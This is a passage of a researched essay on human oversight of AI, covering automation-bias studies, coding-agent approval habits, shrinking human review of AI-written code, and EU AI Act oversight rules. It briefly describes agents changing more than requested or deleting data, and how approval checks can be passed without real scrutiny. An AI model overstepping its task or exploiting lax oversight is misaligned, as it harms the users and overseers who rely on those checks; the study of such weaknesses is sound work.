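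*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, again found that people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. It covered only generative AI, such as language models, and its set of studies was almost entirely new. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and for those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

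AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. Comparing each team with its better partner also makes the teams look slightly worse than they are, because when the partners perform similarly, chance helps decide which one scores higher in an experiment. But CORA's physicians fit the pattern, since they improved on their own accuracy and still did worse than CORA.

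If the AI is better than its supervisor, giving the supervisor the final decision can lower average accuracy. So a hospital can't assume that a doctor's review makes the AI's answers more accurate. The review might still be worthwhile if the doctor catches rare errors that would be disastrous, since catching them would barely change the average. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison was exploratory and those studies may have differed in other ways.

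### Explanations and forced reflection

An explanation should help a supervisor notice bad advice, because the reasons behind bad advice should be worse. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. An AI system advised them by combining an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group also received a written explanation.

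The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Still, seeing the assessments agree made people follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change how often people followed it. Explanations also led people to follow the advice more often and make more accurate decisions.

That improvement does not require better judgement. Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right 75% of the time. Someone who follows its advice in a random 60 of 100 cases and gives the opposite answer in the rest will be right 55 times on average. Following it in 80 cases raises this to 65, although the person still cannot tell good advice from bad. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same change would make the person less accurate.

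Participants were reasonably reassured when the two assessments agreed, since agreement may well be a good sign in a real system. Ignoring disagreement is harder to defend, because it should make advice less credible if agreement makes it more so.

Medical studies have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not solve the problem. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown.

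Explanations can help when they make the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Links to sources might make checking easier in this way, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which links helped people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. CORA's physicians also had sources, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but deciding whether a passage proves a diagnosis can take as much expertise as making the diagnosis.

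Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the advice, for instance by having them commit to an answer first. According to *AI Watchdog*, it has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions, but three versions of it failed when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. CORA's physicians had to commit to an answer and then rate every source, and they still accepted a third of the bad advice that contradicted their answers.

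The kind of question people are asked about an AI system's work seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared different kinds of questions about an AI system's plan and draft. People who had to examine its assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who had to consider "what if" questions missed the most. That was the only significant difference between the groups.

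*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a simpler version, in which people saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted the answer they had already given. They kept their answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong and 41% of the time when it was right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But their overall performance was not significantly different from that of people who saw the advice in the usual way.

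The most encouraging recent result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models, and scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The traffic light gave physicians information about each case, much as the icing display gave pilots the aid's current confidence. We can't tell how much the accuracy information and the traffic light each contributed, and the traffic light would mislead physicians whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

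### How closely people watch agents

A coding agent can read files, change a program and run commands on a developer's computer, and may take dozens of these actions for one request. Depending on the settings, it asks for permission at each step or continues by itself. The developer can therefore supervise both the agent's actions and the code it produces.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about reviewing AI agents' code and approving their actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This could be sensible if the action was harmless, but a command can delete data and a file can contain passwords, and neither problem may show up in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or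 of worrying practices, were more likely to approve actions this way. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and also get tired of approval prompts.

Records of actual use show a similar shift. Anthropic has studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. This rises to over 40% among the most experienced users, according to a third-party summary on jc-aiwiki, while the rate at which people interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. More experienced users thus seem to approve less in advance and instead watch and step in, which is closer to what a pilot does. But interruptions may also rise partly because an agent with more freedom gives its user more to interrupt, and we don't know whether users step in at the right moments.

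The best data on reviewing finished code come from one software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague would normally review.

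| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that drew a written comment from a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so people were still reviewing more than twice as many as before, but the number no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

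Judging by He and colleagues' figures, this seems to reflect a shortage of time rather than complacency. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others, and drew slightly more comments. Late in the study, the company itself began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Parasuraman and Riley would probably have examined the managers' role before the reviewers'.

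The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though this measure would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical.

Public projects show a smaller difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests about eight percentage points less often than other pull requests. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

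### How far the cockpit comparison goes

These studies measured approval and review rather than surprise, so applying the cockpit research to agents involves some guesswork. The closest parallel is that an agent, like a flight computer, takes steps that nobody asked for individually. Developers told Wu and colleagues that they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, chooses an unsuitable approach or changes more than they requested. That last problem resembles the runway change that also deleted the altitude restrictions.

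Feedback can be weak in both cases, even when there is plenty of data. An agent may list every command it ran, but a developer who has to read several hundred lines to find the one that mattered has little observability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which users' difficulty understanding what an agent was doing limited its wider adoption more than any lack of ability did.

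The comparison with the flight deck becomes less accurate when it comes to modes. A coding agent has a few settings that work like modes, and someone who forgets that automatic approval is on could make an ordinary mode error. But no list of modes covers what the agent will do once it starts. Changing the climb rate during altitude capture cancels the capture every time, so a pilot can learn to expect it. An agent may respond differently to the same request, so a developer who has learned from one surprise can't count on the lesson applying next time. Testers also can't run the kind of exhaustive search that Rushby ran on the MD-88 autopilot, because there is no complete description of the agent's behaviour to search. They have to run the agent many times and estimate how often it goes wrong.

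When a supervisor can't predict what an agent will do, limiting the damage it can cause helps. More than half of the responses Wu and colleagues received about what would justify more autonomy were requests for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Developers have an advantage over pilots because they can often stop an agent and restore an earlier version of the program later, unless the agent has sent an email or deleted something that had no backup.

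Developers get less training than pilots, though. An airline pilot has to pass tests on a particular aircraft, while a developer can install an agent and start using it the same afternoon. Developers do get practice: Anthropic says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But the experienced 737-300 pilots also had plenty of practice, and they still had gaps in their knowledge of situations they seldom met.

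*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an article suggesting that an agent could take a type of action without asking once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, unless the action is irreversible or could do widespread damage. This rule could make the approval problem worse, because if people approve without looking, the agent will reach 95% whatever it proposes. An organisation using the rule would need to include some deliberately bad proposals to check whether people reject them.

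### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in some medical devices. Software development is not on the list. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

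- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is not working as expected
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is important because a second pilot catches few errors when both pilots see the situation in the same way. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

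Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

People can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. In Wu and colleagues' study, developers who knew about incidents approved more actions without a close look than other developers did. Neither study compared people who had been warned with similar people who had not, so a warning may do some good. But a provider would have little reason to expect a paragraph about automation bias in the manual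 to solve the problem.

Article 14 can fairly be read as treating awareness as one item on a list and effective oversight as the main duty, but it sets no figure for how many errors an overseer should catch. A right to override the system is also of limited use to someone who has 200 cases to review in a morning. Regulators could ask providers for the kind of evidence that the medical trials produced, with typical users working at a realistic pace on cases that include planted errors. The results would need to show how often users accepted bad advice, how often they rejected good advice, and how often they would have made the same mistakes without the system.
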